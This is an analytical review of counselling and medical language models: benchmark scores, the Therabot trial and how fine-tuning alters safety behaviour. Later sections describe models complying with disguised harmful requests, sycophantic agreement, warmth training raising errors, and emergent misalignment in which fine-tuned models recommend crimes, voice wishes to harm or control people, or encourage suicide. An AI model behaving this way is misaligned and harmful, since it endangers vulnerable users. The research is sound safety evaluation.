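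One of GPT-4o's safety figures must be wrong. According to the article, 86% of its safety ratings were 4 or 5 and the average was 3.33. But even if all of those ratings were 4s and the rest were 1s, the average would be $0.86 \times 4 + 0.14 \times 1 = 3.58$. The statistical test supports GPT-4o's lead, but the size of that lead is uncertain until the error is corrected.

The psychiatrists' agreement is also easy to misread. Han and colleagues report the reliability of the ten raters' average, $R$, which was 0.575 for A.X's cultural appropriateness and 0.211 for GPT-4o's. The standard conversion to the reliability of one rater is

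$$r = \frac{R}{10 - 9R},$$

which gives about 0.12 and 0.03. Individual psychiatrists therefore barely agreed on which of a model's replies were more appropriate than others. Han and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's replies sometimes fitted Korean norms and sometimes didn't. But clear differences of that kind would normally raise this statistic, because raters could see which replies were the bad ones. It would be low if GPT-4o's replies were all about equally appropriate, or if the psychiatrists had different ideas of what was appropriate.

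GPT-5 also scored the replies, but its scores did not show GPT-4o's advantage in safety. It gave GPT-4o 3.90 for safety, slightly less than the 3.96 it gave both of the small Korean models, A.X and EXAONE.

### Whether people get better

Randomised trials can show whether people feel better afterwards, which even psychiatrists' ratings can't, but they are rare in this field. A team at Dartmouth College ran one to test how Therabot, its fine-tuned counselling chatbot, affected patients' symptoms. Therabot also shows how different training texts can affect a chatbot.

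In the podcast *Can a Chatbot Treat Depression?*, Nicholas Jacobson, who leads Therabot's development, said that the team first trained it on hundreds of thousands of conversations from peer-support forums. The Star's *This therapist helped clients feel better. It was AI* (2025) reports that the resulting model "wallowed in despair" and expressed suicidal thoughts of its own. A later version habitually blamed the user's parents. The team then wrote its own material, which Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) describes as simulated CBT sessions by experts. Jacobson told Hepburn, in *The AI Chatbot Will See You Now*, that more than 100 people had spent 100,000 hours on the project, and that the models in the trial were versions of Falcon and Llama 2. These models were already old, so the quality of the dialogue presumably mattered a great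 deal.

In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* (NEJM AI, 2025), Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to Therabot or a waiting list. For four weeks, the Therabot group received daily prompts to use the chatbot, and they could continue without prompts for another four. Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) reports average symptom reductions of 51% for depression, 31% for anxiety and 19% for concerns related to eating disorders.

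Those percentages compare people with their own earlier scores, and people who join a trial when they feel bad tend to improve somewhat anyway. The stronger evidence is that the Therabot group improved significantly more than the waiting-list group at four and eight weeks, in all three conditions. Answer ratings don't measure this effect or what happens over many exchanges. Participants who used Therabot sent it 260 messages on average and rated their bond with it about as highly as patients typically rate theirs with a therapist. This suggests that it rarely answered them with an abstract or a comment on their writing.

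A waiting list controls for the passage of time, but not for attention, daily prompts or the hope of being helped. Daily messages from a friend might have helped too. The trial also doesn't show that the fine-tuning was responsible, since nobody received an untuned Llama 2 or a general chatbot. *Therabot Study Flawed and Biased*, a letter in MindSite News from the chair of a psychotherapists' network, criticises the method and accuses the researchers of bias. Heinz and colleagues themselves call for an active control group and a comparison with the same amount of in-person therapy.

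*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) used a more informative design, randomly assigning 185 adults to a generative chatbot for solution-focused therapy, to ChatGPT, or to assessment only. With about 62 people in each group, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two groups. The difference between two competent chatbots could well be smaller, so a conclusive trial would need several times as many people.

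Other evidence suggests that Therabot's results on anxiety may not generalise. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* (2026) pooled trials of CBT chatbots, which were not necessarily fine-tuned language models. Compared with control groups, the chatbots reduced depression by 0.40 standard deviations across ten studies, but reduced anxiety by only 0.03 across eight studies, which is indistinguishable from zero.

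### The people behind the chatbot

Jacobson told Hepburn that staff had monitored every message between the Therabot group and the chatbot in near real time. Separate models estimated the risk of suicide, self-harm and violence. When they detected danger, the app showed a flashing button for emergency services and paged the team, who contacted the person. Staff intervened 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts and corrected the chatbot 13 times after inappropriate replies such as medical advice.

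If about half of the participants received Therabot, they sent it roughly 26,000 messages, and the 13 replies that staff corrected were about one in 2,000. A test with 100 questions would probably miss a fault that rare, but over a whole course of treatment those 13 replies could have reached one user in eight. The trial's benefits and safety record are therefore those of a chatbot supervised by staff. According to Dartmouth, the researchers warned that such systems can become dangerous in a crisis without clinicians' oversight.

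Lighter supervision may be possible. In *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* (2026), a pilot without a control group, 8% of participants set off an automatic alert. Staff reviewed every alert within two hours and found that none required them to contact the person. This shows that a small team can handle the alerts, but it doesn't show how many dangerous messages failed to set one off. Finding those messages requires someone to read at least a sample of the conversations that set off no alert.

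Valley News (2026) reported that Therabot was available only in research studies as of August 2026. Jacobson said the team's later trials would depend more on automatic risk detection and less on people reading everything. Those trials should give a better idea of what Therabot can do with the amount of supervision a public service could afford.

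## Specialised and general-purpose models compared

People who run a counselling service need to know which model gives the best answers. Developers who are deciding whether to collect counselling data need to know how much the extra training improves a model. Suppose a specialised model scores $S$ on some test, the model its developers started from scores $B$, and the best general-purpose model scores $G$. Then

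$$S - G = (S - B) + (B - G).$$

The service cares about the whole difference, $S - G$, while the developers care about $S - B$, the effect of specialisation. The rest, $B - G$, is the difference between the starting model and the best one. It is usually negative because developers tend to start from small open models. Specialisation can therefore improve the starting model and still leave it a worse choice than the best one.

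### Medical models and their starting points

Early results were discouraging. In *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2025) compared ten medical language models with the base models they came from, extending a comparison first published in 2024. They chose the best prompt for each model separately, because a prompt chosen for the medical model can understate its base model's performance. With three worked examples in the prompt, the medical models did significantly better in 12.4% of comparisons on medical knowledge and significantly worse in 38.2%. On questions about clinical notes, they did better in 26.7% and worse in 56.7%.

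Many of the specialised models' losses on medical knowledge came from the format of their answers. When Jeong and colleagues let the models output only an answer letter, the share of comparisons that the specialised models lost fell from 38.2% to 14.6%, and most comparisons became ties. Meditron-70B, tested without worked examples on 13 tests, had no wins and five losses before this change, and four wins and three losses after it. The extra training seems to have harmed the models' ability to answer as instructed more than it harmed their knowledge.

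Dorfner, Dada and colleagues (2024), in *Biomedical Large Languages Models Seem Not to Be Superior to Generalist Models*, tested models on diagnostic cases they were unlikely to have seen in training. On 347 cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the medical model OpenBioLLM-8B scored 30.0% and Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 64.3%. The gap is probably larger than the harm from medical fine-tuning, because Jeong and colleagues list the base version of Llama 3 as OpenBioLLM-8B's starting point, so the gap also includes the benefit of Meta's instruction tuning. The 70B version of OpenBioLLM did start from an Instruct model, and the medical and general models scored almost the same at that size (74.1% and 74.6%).

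Newer medical models have compared better with the models they were fine-tuned from. For *Medmarks*, a suite of 30 medical benchmarks, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) tested 61 models and excluded older medical ones as outdated. They report win rates, where a win rate is roughly the share of comparisons with other models that a model wins, rather than the share of questions it answers correctly. The table gives the win rates on tasks with checkable answers, such as exam questions and medical calculations.

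| Medical model | Starting model | Medical model's win rate | Starting model's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 4B | Gemma 3 4B | 0.378 | 0.321 |
| MedGemma 27B | Gemma 3 27B | 0.502 | 0.461 |
| AntAngelMed 100B | Ling Flash 2.0 | 0.552 | 0.517 |
| Baichuan-M2 32B | Qwen2.5 32B | 0.552 | 0.500 |
| Baichuan-M3 235B | Qwen3 235B Thinking | 0.598 | 0.603 |

AntAngelMed's gain is doubtful because the paper elsewhere gives the two rates as 0.489 and 0.487. Baichuan-M2 writes out its reasoning before it answers and its starting model doesn't, so part of its gain may come from that reasoning rather than from medical training.

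Baichuan-M3 improved on open-ended tasks, such as answering patients' questions, but not on the checkable ones. Its win rate on the open-ended tasks was 0.568, against 0.516 for Qwen3. That was also higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.500) and Gemini 3 Pro Preview (0.471), but lower than GPT-5.2 (0.639). LLM judges scored most of these answers, so M3 may have learned to write better answers or only answers that such judges score highly.

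The clearest gain on exam questions comes from *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, in which Buskila (2026) compared MedGemma 4B with Gemma 3 4B under identical conditions. MedGemma, which Google adapted to medical text and images, answered 53.3% of 1,273 questions correctly, compared with 46.4% for Gemma. MedGemma was right on 231 questions that Gemma got wrong, and the reverse was true of 144. The gain is well beyond what chance would explain, but MedGemma still missed nearly half the questions, which makes it a poor source of medical facts.

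### What changed in the training

Five of the ten models that Jeong and colleagues tested had learned at least partly from PubMed papers, as Meditron did. Many developers now add reinforcement learning after instruction tuning. It works like RLHF, except that a program or an LLM judge gives each answer $y$ to a question $x$ its reward $r(x, y)$. Training raises the expected reward

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(y \mid x)}\bigl[r(x, y)\bigr],$$

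where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. Unlike the earlier loss functions, this should give a model no credit for answering a patient with a research abstract.

Baichuan trained its M2 model this way, using a simulated patient and a second system that generated marking criteria for each case. Warner and colleagues have prepared eight of their datasets for the same kind of training. For example, a program checks the medical calculations, and an LLM judge scores the reasoning about cases. The method depends heavily on the reward. If the judge gives longer answers higher scores, the model will learn to write long answers.

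It is hard to credit the new methods with all of the improvement since 2024, because the starting models are also much stronger and the marking is more forgiving. Warner and colleagues noticed that medically trained models often gave the right option in the wrong format, so they wrote a marking program that accepts several formats. Jeong and colleagues had counted an output as wrong if it matched more than one option, even when one of them was correct.

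None of these benchmarks measures how specialisation affects a person in distress. Oh, Kim and Choi (2026) compare specialised and general-purpose models more directly in *When Retrieval Helps*. They fine-tuned Gemma-4-E4B-it, a small instruction-tuned Google model, on MentalChat16K, then had the original and fine-tuned versions answer the *CounselBench* questions. In automatic scoring, the original model did better on overall quality (4.39 against 4.15 out of 5), empathy (4.92 against 4.81) and specificity (3.99 against 3.92).

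The untuned model gave medical advice in 4 of its 100 answers and the tuned model in none, a difference that may be due to chance ($p = 0.125$). The loss of quality after tuning fits Xu and colleagues' finding that the same training data helped weak models a great deal and strong ones hardly at all.

### Twelve models on counselling and crises

In *TrustMH-Bench*, Xiong and colleagues did not test any of the base models from which the specialised models were fine-tuned. Their results can therefore help readers choose among existing models, but are only indirect evidence about the effect of specialisation. The table gives results from five of their tests.

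| Model | Counselling (0–1) | Emotional support (0–5) | Recognising the type of crisis (0–1) | Responding to a crisis (1–5) | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *General-purpose* | | | | | |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.924 | 4.95 | 0.70 | 4.54 | 98.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.861 | 4.28 | 0.94 | 3.86 | 82.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.947 | 4.59 | 0.71 | 4.11 | 97.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.882 | 4.18 | 0.81 | 4.08 | 90.0% |
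| Qwen3-235B | 0.943 | 4.45 | 0.85 | 4.08 | 88.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.965 | 4.63 | 0.74 | 4.22 | 75.2% |
| *Specialised* | | | | | |
| SoulChat2 | 0.812 | 3.14 | 0.56 | 3.41 | 64.0% |
| Simpsybot | 0.788 | 3.39 | 0.55 | 3.53 | 65.2% |
| PsycoLLM | 0.724 | 3.23 | 0.62 | 3.39 | 82.0% |
| MentaLLaMA | 0.710 | 3.49 | 0.58 | 3.76 | 97.9% |
| Meditron3-8B | 0.676 | 3.54 | 0.57 | 3.49 | 81.6% |
| Meditron3-70B | 0.756 | 3.55 | 0.77 | 3.69 | 87.9% |

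Every general-purpose model scored higher than every specialised one on both counselling and emotional support. Xiong and colleagues write that the specialised models "perform creditably in conversational tasks", but this is true only relative to those models' results on knowledge. The specialised models answered 25% to 54% of medical licensing exam questions correctly, compared with 62% to 88% for the general-purpose models. GPT-4.1 scored the conversations and may favour the style of its successor, GPT-5.1, but that could not explain why models from four other companies also scored higher than the specialised ones.

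The counselling score is the average of four marks, each divided by its maximum. MentaLLaMA's 0.710 combines 0.81 for comprehensiveness, 0.55 for professionalism, 0.65 for authenticity and 0.83 for safety. "Safety" covers only privacy and respect for the client's views, so a high mark isn't evidence that a model can handle a crisis. One authenticity criterion is whether the client's emotions fit the situation, but the tested model doesn't write the client's lines. Every model therefore gets some of the same marks, which probably makes the gaps between models look smaller than they are.

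Language probably also affects how the specialised models rank. The counselling test comes from a Chinese dataset, and two Chinese models, SoulChat2 and Simpsybot, lead the specialised group on it. On the emotional-support test, which comes from an English dataset, all three Chinese models (the third is PsycoLLM) score below MentaLLaMA and the two Meditrons. These results therefore don't show which of the six is the best counsellor.

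### Danger, refusal and agreement

Xiong and colleagues split crisis handling into recognising the danger and responding to it. They measure recognition with the F1 score, which combines the share of real cases a model finds with the share of the cases it flags that are real, and average it over the types of crisis (macro-F1). Meditron3-70B scored 0.77, above GPT-5.1, Claude and DeepSeek, but the other specialised models scored well below every general-purpose model.

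The specialised models' most worrying mistake was to classify messages about violent thoughts as no crisis. The published averages for this category are all multiples of 1/21, so the test evidently included 21 such messages. Simpsybot recognised none of them and SoulChat2 probably one. Among the general-purpose models, GPT-5.1 also did badly, with an F1 of 0.52, while the much smaller GPT-4o-mini reached 0.92. On a separate test of judging the severity of suicide risk, the specialised models scored between 0.22 and 0.34 and the general-purpose ones between 0.43 and 0.57. The specialised models tended to underestimate the risk.

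For responses to a crisis, a score of 3 generally means that the model shows empathy but leaves out essential steps such as urging professional help. A 4 means that it includes most of them. The specialised models averaged between 3.39 and 3.76, but messages without any crisis raised those averages. On self-harm, four of the six averaged below 3. At 2, the rubric describes a reply that ignores the disclosure or gives unrelated advice, which comes close to not replying at all. (A summary ranking in the paper puts PsycoLLM second for crisis responses, but its average is the lowest of the twelve.)

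MentaLLaMA had the highest average of the specialised models for crisis responses, and it refused 97.9% of harmful requests. Xiong and colleagues wrote these requests to break professional rules for therapists, then disguised them with tricks for getting around a model's safeguards, such as forbidding it to use the words of a refusal. A small classifier labelled each output as a refusal or not. MentaLLaMA's result may reflect the caution of the Llama 2 chat model it came from. The classifier may also have counted some comments on the requests as refusals. The test contained no harmless requests disguised in the same way, so a model that refused everything would have scored 100%.

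SoulChat2 and Simpsybot complied with about a third of the harmful requests. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards, but without results for the models these two were built from, it is unclear how strong their safeguards were before fine-tuning. DeepSeek, which had the best counselling results in the table, complied with a quarter. GPT-5.1 had a very high toxicity score, 0.978 out of 1, but it complied so rarely that the score is based on about seven answers.

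Xiong and colleagues tested whether twelve models were sycophantic, meaning that they agreed with people when they should have objected. They gave each model statements in which someone describes doing something harmful or irresponsible, and counted how often it objected. Simpsybot, a specialised model, did about as badly as GPT-4o-mini, a popular general-purpose one, objecting 35.4% of the time compared with 36.0%. About half of the models objected less than 50% of the time.

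However, the scoring is rather hard on counselling models, because only explicit criticism of the action counts as an objection. If a model expresses sympathy and asks what led up to the incident, GPT-4.1 has to label the answer neutral, which counts against the model. Many counsellors would begin that way, so a low score may reflect either sycophancy or patience. Researchers could use a test with several turns to check whether the model eventually objects.

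### Where the specialised models did better

The specialised models' scores fell less when the messages were garbled. Xiong and colleagues changed letters, words and whole sentences, altering up to 7% of characters or 20% of words. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score for emotional support fell from 4.59 to 1.92, the largest drop of any model.

How models handle hard-to-read messages matters because people in distress don't always type carefully. But a model that gives everyone much the same reassurance loses far less when a message becomes hard to read than one that responds to the details. Some of the changes to the messages also inserted negations, which can reverse what the person meant. The specialised models were not steady on every task. Simpsybot's accuracy in identifying a disorder from someone's posts fell from 50% to 21%, the worst result on that test.

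Meditron3-70B also chose the expected answer to questions about ethical dilemmas most often (76%), and GPT-5.1 least often (60%). On average, the specialised models scored about five percentage points higher than the general-purpose ones. However, GPT-4.1 rated GPT-5.1's reasoning above Meditron3-70B's on all five ethical principles. It is unclear from these scores alone whether GPT-5.1 argued well for wrong answers or some of the dilemmas have more than one defensible answer.

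The privacy results depend almost entirely on the measure. In one test, a colleague asks a counsellor about a named client. The specialised models used the client's name in 40% to 71% of their answers, and most of the general-purpose models did so in 55% to 77%. But a refusal such as "I can't discuss Xiao Jun" also contains the name, and it reveals nothing the colleague didn't know. A second language model, used to check the answers for information that identified the client, found it in 58% to 87% of the specialised models' answers and in no more than 8% of the general-purpose models' answers.

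### MIND and its unanswered questions

*Performance of a domain-specific large language model in answering patient questions* compared the psychiatry system MIND with ChatGPT and OpenEvidence, and MIND came first on all six criteria. The paper calls MIND "fine-tuned", but MIND's developers didn't change any weights. They took an open model of 7 to 20 billion parameters and added clinician-approved sample answers to its prompt, along with whatever a search program finds in patient information from seven organisations, including the US Food and Drug Administration. All 50 questions were about one antidepressant, escitalopram, so the study tests how to supply facts about a drug and has little bearing on counselling.

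An automated system gave the marks that put MIND first, and they hardly varied. ChatGPT averaged 2.97 out of 5 for accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.16, and MIND averaged 3.97. If the marks were whole numbers, ChatGPT got 37 threes and one two, and MIND got 37 fours and one three. It seems unlikely that 37 of 38 answers were equally accurate. The marks may instead reflect something that all of MIND's answers shared, such as their length. MIND's answers averaged 84 words, and ChatGPT's averaged 45.

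By contrast, ten psychiatrists who didn't know which system had written which answer rated 78.9% of ChatGPT's answers accurate, against 71.6% of MIND's. They rated MIND's answers complete more often (70.3% against 56.3%) and the two systems equally safe. When asked to choose, they preferred ChatGPT's answer 57.6% of the time. They agreed only slightly with one another, and most of the preference for ChatGPT came from the four with the least experience.

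Leaving out the 12 questions that MIND couldn't answer also flatters it. One of them was "Will escitalopram change my personality?", to which it replied that it had found nothing relevant in its documents. If each missing answer gets a mark of 1, MIND's average for accuracy over all 50 questions falls to

$$\frac{38 \times 3.97 + 12 \times 1}{50} \approx 3.26.$$

ChatGPT would still be behind MIND unless it averaged about 4.2 on those 12 questions, which is unlikely given its other scores. But OpenEvidence would need an average of only 2.2 on them to overtake MIND, and it averaged 3.61 on the rest. MIND would probably also lose its lead among the psychiatrists, since 70.3% of 38 answers is only about 53% of 50 questions.

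A mark of 1 may be too harsh. MIND's developers argue that it was right to leave questions about drug interactions to a doctor, and a wrong answer could do real harm. A fair scoring rule could give credit for declining such questions, as long as ChatGPT and OpenEvidence could earn it on the same terms. That argument doesn't apply to the question about personality, which needed only the kind of basic information found in a leaflet.

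### Looking things up instead of retraining

As an alternative to specialised training, MIND adds relevant passages to the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Since the weights stay the same, the model can't lose its ability to reply, and correcting a fact only requires editing a document. However, a passage may suit the topic but not the person, and lead the model to give advice it would otherwise have left out.

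Oh and colleagues tried to limit that risk by retrieving only when it seemed useful. They gave their tuned Gemma model a collection of 40 documents on coping, mental illness and safety. In the selective version, the model first drafts an answer without them. It then rates from 1 to 5 how much the person needs an explanation ($u_{\text{info}}$) or help with coping ($u_{\text{cope}}$), and how much more specific the draft should be ($u_{\text{spec}}$). The system searches the documents if

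$$\max(u_{\text{info}}, u_{\text{cope}}) \ge 4 \quad \text{or} \quad \frac{u_{\text{info}} + u_{\text{cope}} + u_{\text{spec}}}{3} \ge 3.25.$$

If the message mentions a danger such as suicide or abuse, it skips the ratings and goes straight to the safety documents.

Retrieving documents for every question raised specificity from 3.92 to 3.97 but lowered overall quality from 4.15 to 4.12. On the adversarial *CounselBench* questions, it also led the model to suggest more therapy techniques and make more unsupported assumptions. The selective version retrieved documents for 9% of the ordinary questions and scored 4.17 for overall quality. Its gain of 0.02 over no retrieval amounts to roughly two rating points in total across 100 answers, of which only about nine could change. On the adversarial questions, it did no better than the tuned model without documents, so its main benefit was avoiding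 the harm of constant retrieval, which a developer can also avoid by not retrieving.

Oh and colleagues didn't try retrieval with the untuned model, which had scored 4.39 without any documents, higher than all three tuned versions. That would have tested directly whether retrieval can replace training. Buskila ran this test on exam questions. Retrieved explanations raised Gemma's score from 46.4% to 47.3%, still well below the 53.3% MedGemma scored without them, and lowered MedGemma's score to 51.4%. Neither change was significant. Both models were small, and a larger one might make better use of them.

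### Size and age

Baichuan-M3 illustrates the equation at the start of this section. On open-ended tasks, its win rate was 0.052 higher than that of its base model, Qwen3, but still 0.071 lower than GPT-5.2's, because Qwen3 was 0.123 behind GPT-5.2. Comparing only M3 and GPT-5.2 would wrongly suggest that medical training had failed.

The age of the starting model can matter more than the medical training. On the journal cases that Dorfner and colleagues used, the medical model Med42-70B scored 56.5%, compared with 43.5% for Llama 2's chat version of the same size. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a newer general-purpose model about a ninth as large, scored 64.3%. The pattern was similar for Baichuan-M2 on the checkable tasks in *Medmarks*. It scored 0.552, well above its starting model, but a newer general-purpose Qwen of about the same size scored 0.559. The medical training still helped on open-ended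 tasks, where Baichuan-M2 was ahead by 0.476 to 0.413.

Model size seems to matter more for some skills than others. The 70B version of Meditron3 was much better than the 8B version at recognising the type of crisis (0.77 against 0.57) and at exam questions (54% against 41%), but the two scored almost the same for emotional support (3.55 against 3.54). Most of the specialised models in *TrustMH-Bench* are small, so much of their poor crisis recognition may be due to size. Their lower scores for emotional support are harder to explain by size.

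As with MentaLLaMA, running the same tests on the starting models would separate these influences. SoulChat2 and both versions of Meditron3 were fine-tuned from Llama 3.1, which anyone can download. If the untuned Llama models scored above 4 for emotional support, that would mean the specialised training had lowered the specialised models' scores.

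## What fine-tuning does to safety behaviour

The *TrustMH-Bench* results do not show whether fine-tuning made SoulChat2 and Simpsybot more willing to comply with harmful requests. Other researchers have tested models before and after further training and found that fine-tuning can change safety behaviour in several ways, some of which a test of refusals would miss.

The resulting faults are hard to spot because the answers can still be valid, fluent and on topic, as in these invented examples. A man writes that he has stopped taking lithium because a friend called it poison, and the reply endorses this dangerous belief by praising him for listening to his body. A woman says she has given away her dog and feels calm for the first time in months. The reply congratulates her on finding peace, even though giving away something precious can be a warning sign of suicide. A student describes a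 sleepless, excitable week, and the reply diagnoses her with bipolar disorder and tells her which drug to ask for. Researchers call such behaviour misaligned, meaning that it departs from what the developers intended.

### How harmless data can weaken safety training

Developers use instruction tuning and preference training to teach a general-purpose model to refuse harmful requests and to add cautions. Anyone who then fine-tunes the model usually computes the loss on new examples only. The same weights produce the old behaviour and the new, but nothing in the loss protects the old. Let $\ell_{\text{new}}$ be the loss on a new example and $\ell_{\text{safe}}$ the loss on a safe answer to some dangerous message. One small training step of size $\eta$ changes the second by about

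$$\Delta \ell_{\text{safe}} \approx -\eta\, \nabla \ell_{\text{safe}} \cdot \nabla \ell_{\text{new}}.$$

Training on the new example makes the safe answer more likely if the two gradients point in similar directions, and less likely if they point in opposing directions, even though the example is harmless. Training on thousands of dialogues in which the helper always does what the client asks could make safe answers less likely in this way.

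Safety training also seems to affect mainly the first few tokens of an answer, according to evidence reviewed in *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (2026). A refusal depends heavily on its opening words because the model continues as it began. Counselling replies tend to open with sympathy and then offer help, so training on them could plausibly replace an opening that would have led to a warning. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists other explanations for why fine-tuning weakens safety, including that safety depends on a small part of the weights and that a tuned model tends to revert towards what it learned in its much larger original training.

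Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, measured how fine-tuning on harmless data affects safety. They trained two models for one pass on Alpaca and Dolly, popular collections of everyday requests with helpful answers. They gave each model the same 330 harmful requests before and after training, and GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful. The table shows the share of answers that scored 5.

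| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

Larger training steps and smaller batches generally did more damage to safety behaviour, but extra passes over the data did not necessarily add to it. A developer's training settings can therefore matter as well as the training text.

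The Alpaca and Dolly datasets resemble counselling data in being benign and mostly helpful, but they cover different subjects. The drops in safety were also consistently large for malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning, which people rarely bring to a counsellor. The experiment is good evidence that fine-tuning on harmless data can erode refusals, but it is weaker evidence of how a fine-tuned model would respond to someone in danger, and both models tested are now old.

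### Harmful requests to medical models

*MedSafetyBench* (Han, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) tested models on harmful medical requests, such as asking how a doctor could pressure a patient into unnecessary surgery. The 1,800 requests were based on the American Medical Association's nine principles of ethics, and 25 doctors checked samples. GPT-3.5 rated each model's compliance from 1 (full refusal) to 5 (full compliance). On the half of the test requests that GPT-4 had written, the medical models averaged between 1.90 and 2.98. They complied more than safety-trained general-purpose models did.

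As far as the researchers knew, neither the medical models nor the base models they came from had received any safety training. Meditron's developers, for example, released it as a base model. Medical training therefore had little safety behaviour to damage, though this result is easy to misread as evidence of such damage.

The requests also mostly concern misconduct by clinicians. A counselling model needs to refuse some of them, but its users are far more likely to describe their own lives than to ask for help faking a trial result. The scoring treats refusal as the safest answer, but a person who mentions suicide needs the model to keep talking with them and direct them to urgent help.

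*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) compared 14 pairs of medical models and their general counterparts, including versions of Meditron3 and MedGemma. The models controlled a simulated robot in a patient's room and received 270 harmful commands, such as an order to ignore an emergency alarm. Medical fine-tuning did not significantly improve overall safety. Among open models, size and release date mattered most for safety.

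Commands to a robot are very different from a plea for help, and an average over 14 pairs could hide models that became safer and others that became less safe. But the design is worth copying in counselling research. Nakao and Takemoto also rewrote every harmful command as a harmless one, which exposes a model that looks safe only because it refuses everything.

In a comparison closer to counselling, Oh and colleagues found that their Gemma model gave medical advice slightly less often after training on MentalChat16K. The difference may be due to chance, and the comparison doesn't test refusals or crisis recognition.

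### The cost of warmth

Many developers fine-tune counselling models to sound more empathetic. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested what else this changes. They took 3,667 model replies from 1,617 conversations people had with ChatGPT, and had GPT-4o rewrite each reply in a warmer style while keeping its meaning and facts. They then trained five models, ranging from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies.

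The researchers tested the models on general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medical exam questions. They also asked questions with added remarks, such as the user saying they felt sad or believed a wrong answer. The original models got 4% to 35% of the questions without these remarks wrong, depending on the task. The table shows how much higher the warm models' error rates were on average.

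| What the message contained | Extra errors, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a false belief | 11.0 |
| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The Oxford Internet Institute's summary (2026) gives the example of the claim that coughing can prevent a heart attack. Most models label this a hoax, but a model fine-tuned for warmth might describe coughing as "an interesting response". A frightened reader could take that as encouragement.

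Fine-tuning in general probably did not cause the increase in errors. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, neutral style, the changes in error rate ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. The warm models gave somewhat shorter answers, but controlling for length only reduced the average increase in error rate from 7.4 to 7.0 points. Prompting the original models to be warm, instead of training them, had a smaller and less consistent effect.

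The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as before. The training data may explain why this seems to conflict with the results of Qi and colleagues. Ibrahim and colleagues deliberately included refusals, which were one of six equally sampled types of conversation. A counselling dataset with few refusals could make a model both more agreeable and less likely to refuse.

These conversations were not counselling sessions, and the tests had checkable answers. Real counselling data are more emotional, which could make the effect larger. But a skilled therapist can be warm while disagreeing, and a model might learn this from good examples, which Ibrahim and colleagues suggest as a possible remedy. A dataset in which a language model has added sympathy to every reply is more like the one they used, so I expect its effects to be more similar too.

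### Bad medical advice and unrelated questions

Training a model on bad advice in one field can also affect its answers on other subjects. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of several fields, including health, law and car maintenance. For each question, it wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They then fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers and asked the copies 44 questions, most of them about other subjects.

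The models trained on correct advice stayed well behaved, but those trained on wrong advice sometimes recommended crimes or wrote that they wanted to harm or control people, a result known as emergent misalignment. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice, which is worrying because reviewers are more likely to miss subtle errors.

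One explanation is that the model learns what sort of character would give such answers. Suppose a model could answer either as a careful helper or as a harmful character. After training on questions $q_i$ with answers $r_i$, the odds of the harmful character would become

$$\frac{p(\text{harmful})}{p(\text{careful})} \prod_i \frac{p(r_i \mid q_i, \text{harmful})}{p(r_i \mid q_i, \text{careful})}.$$

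A well-meaning character is nearly as likely as a malicious one to make an honest mistake, so fine-tuning a model on such mistakes barely changes the odds that it will act as the malicious one. Fine-tuning on advice that only a malicious person would give raises those odds a great deal, and the malicious character then also answers questions about money or politics. A model doesn't calculate these odds, but there is evidence for something like them. Wang and colleagues found an internal pattern of activity associated with toxic characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

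Later work supports the main finding. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), 26.8% of a medically fine-tuned model's answers to questions outside its field were misaligned. But *Position* (2026), a critique of this research, reports rates of 5.9% and 4.5% among coherent answers after training on unusual but harmless preferences. A low rate may therefore show only that training has made a model's behaviour less stable.

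A well-made counselling dataset should contain very little advice this bad. Ordinary human error also seems less dangerous than deliberately wrong answers. When Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on human-written data, including poor answers to maths questions, misalignment stayed below 1% as long as the model remained coherent.

But the starting model made a difference. A version of GPT-4o that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests gave misaligned answers 7% of the time before any further training, and about half of these encouraged suicide in reply to an ordinary question about a problem in the user's life. Further training on some datasets, including harmless human-written ones, raised the overall rate of misaligned answers as much as threefold. Developers of counselling models should therefore start from a model with safety training, however good their training dialogues are.

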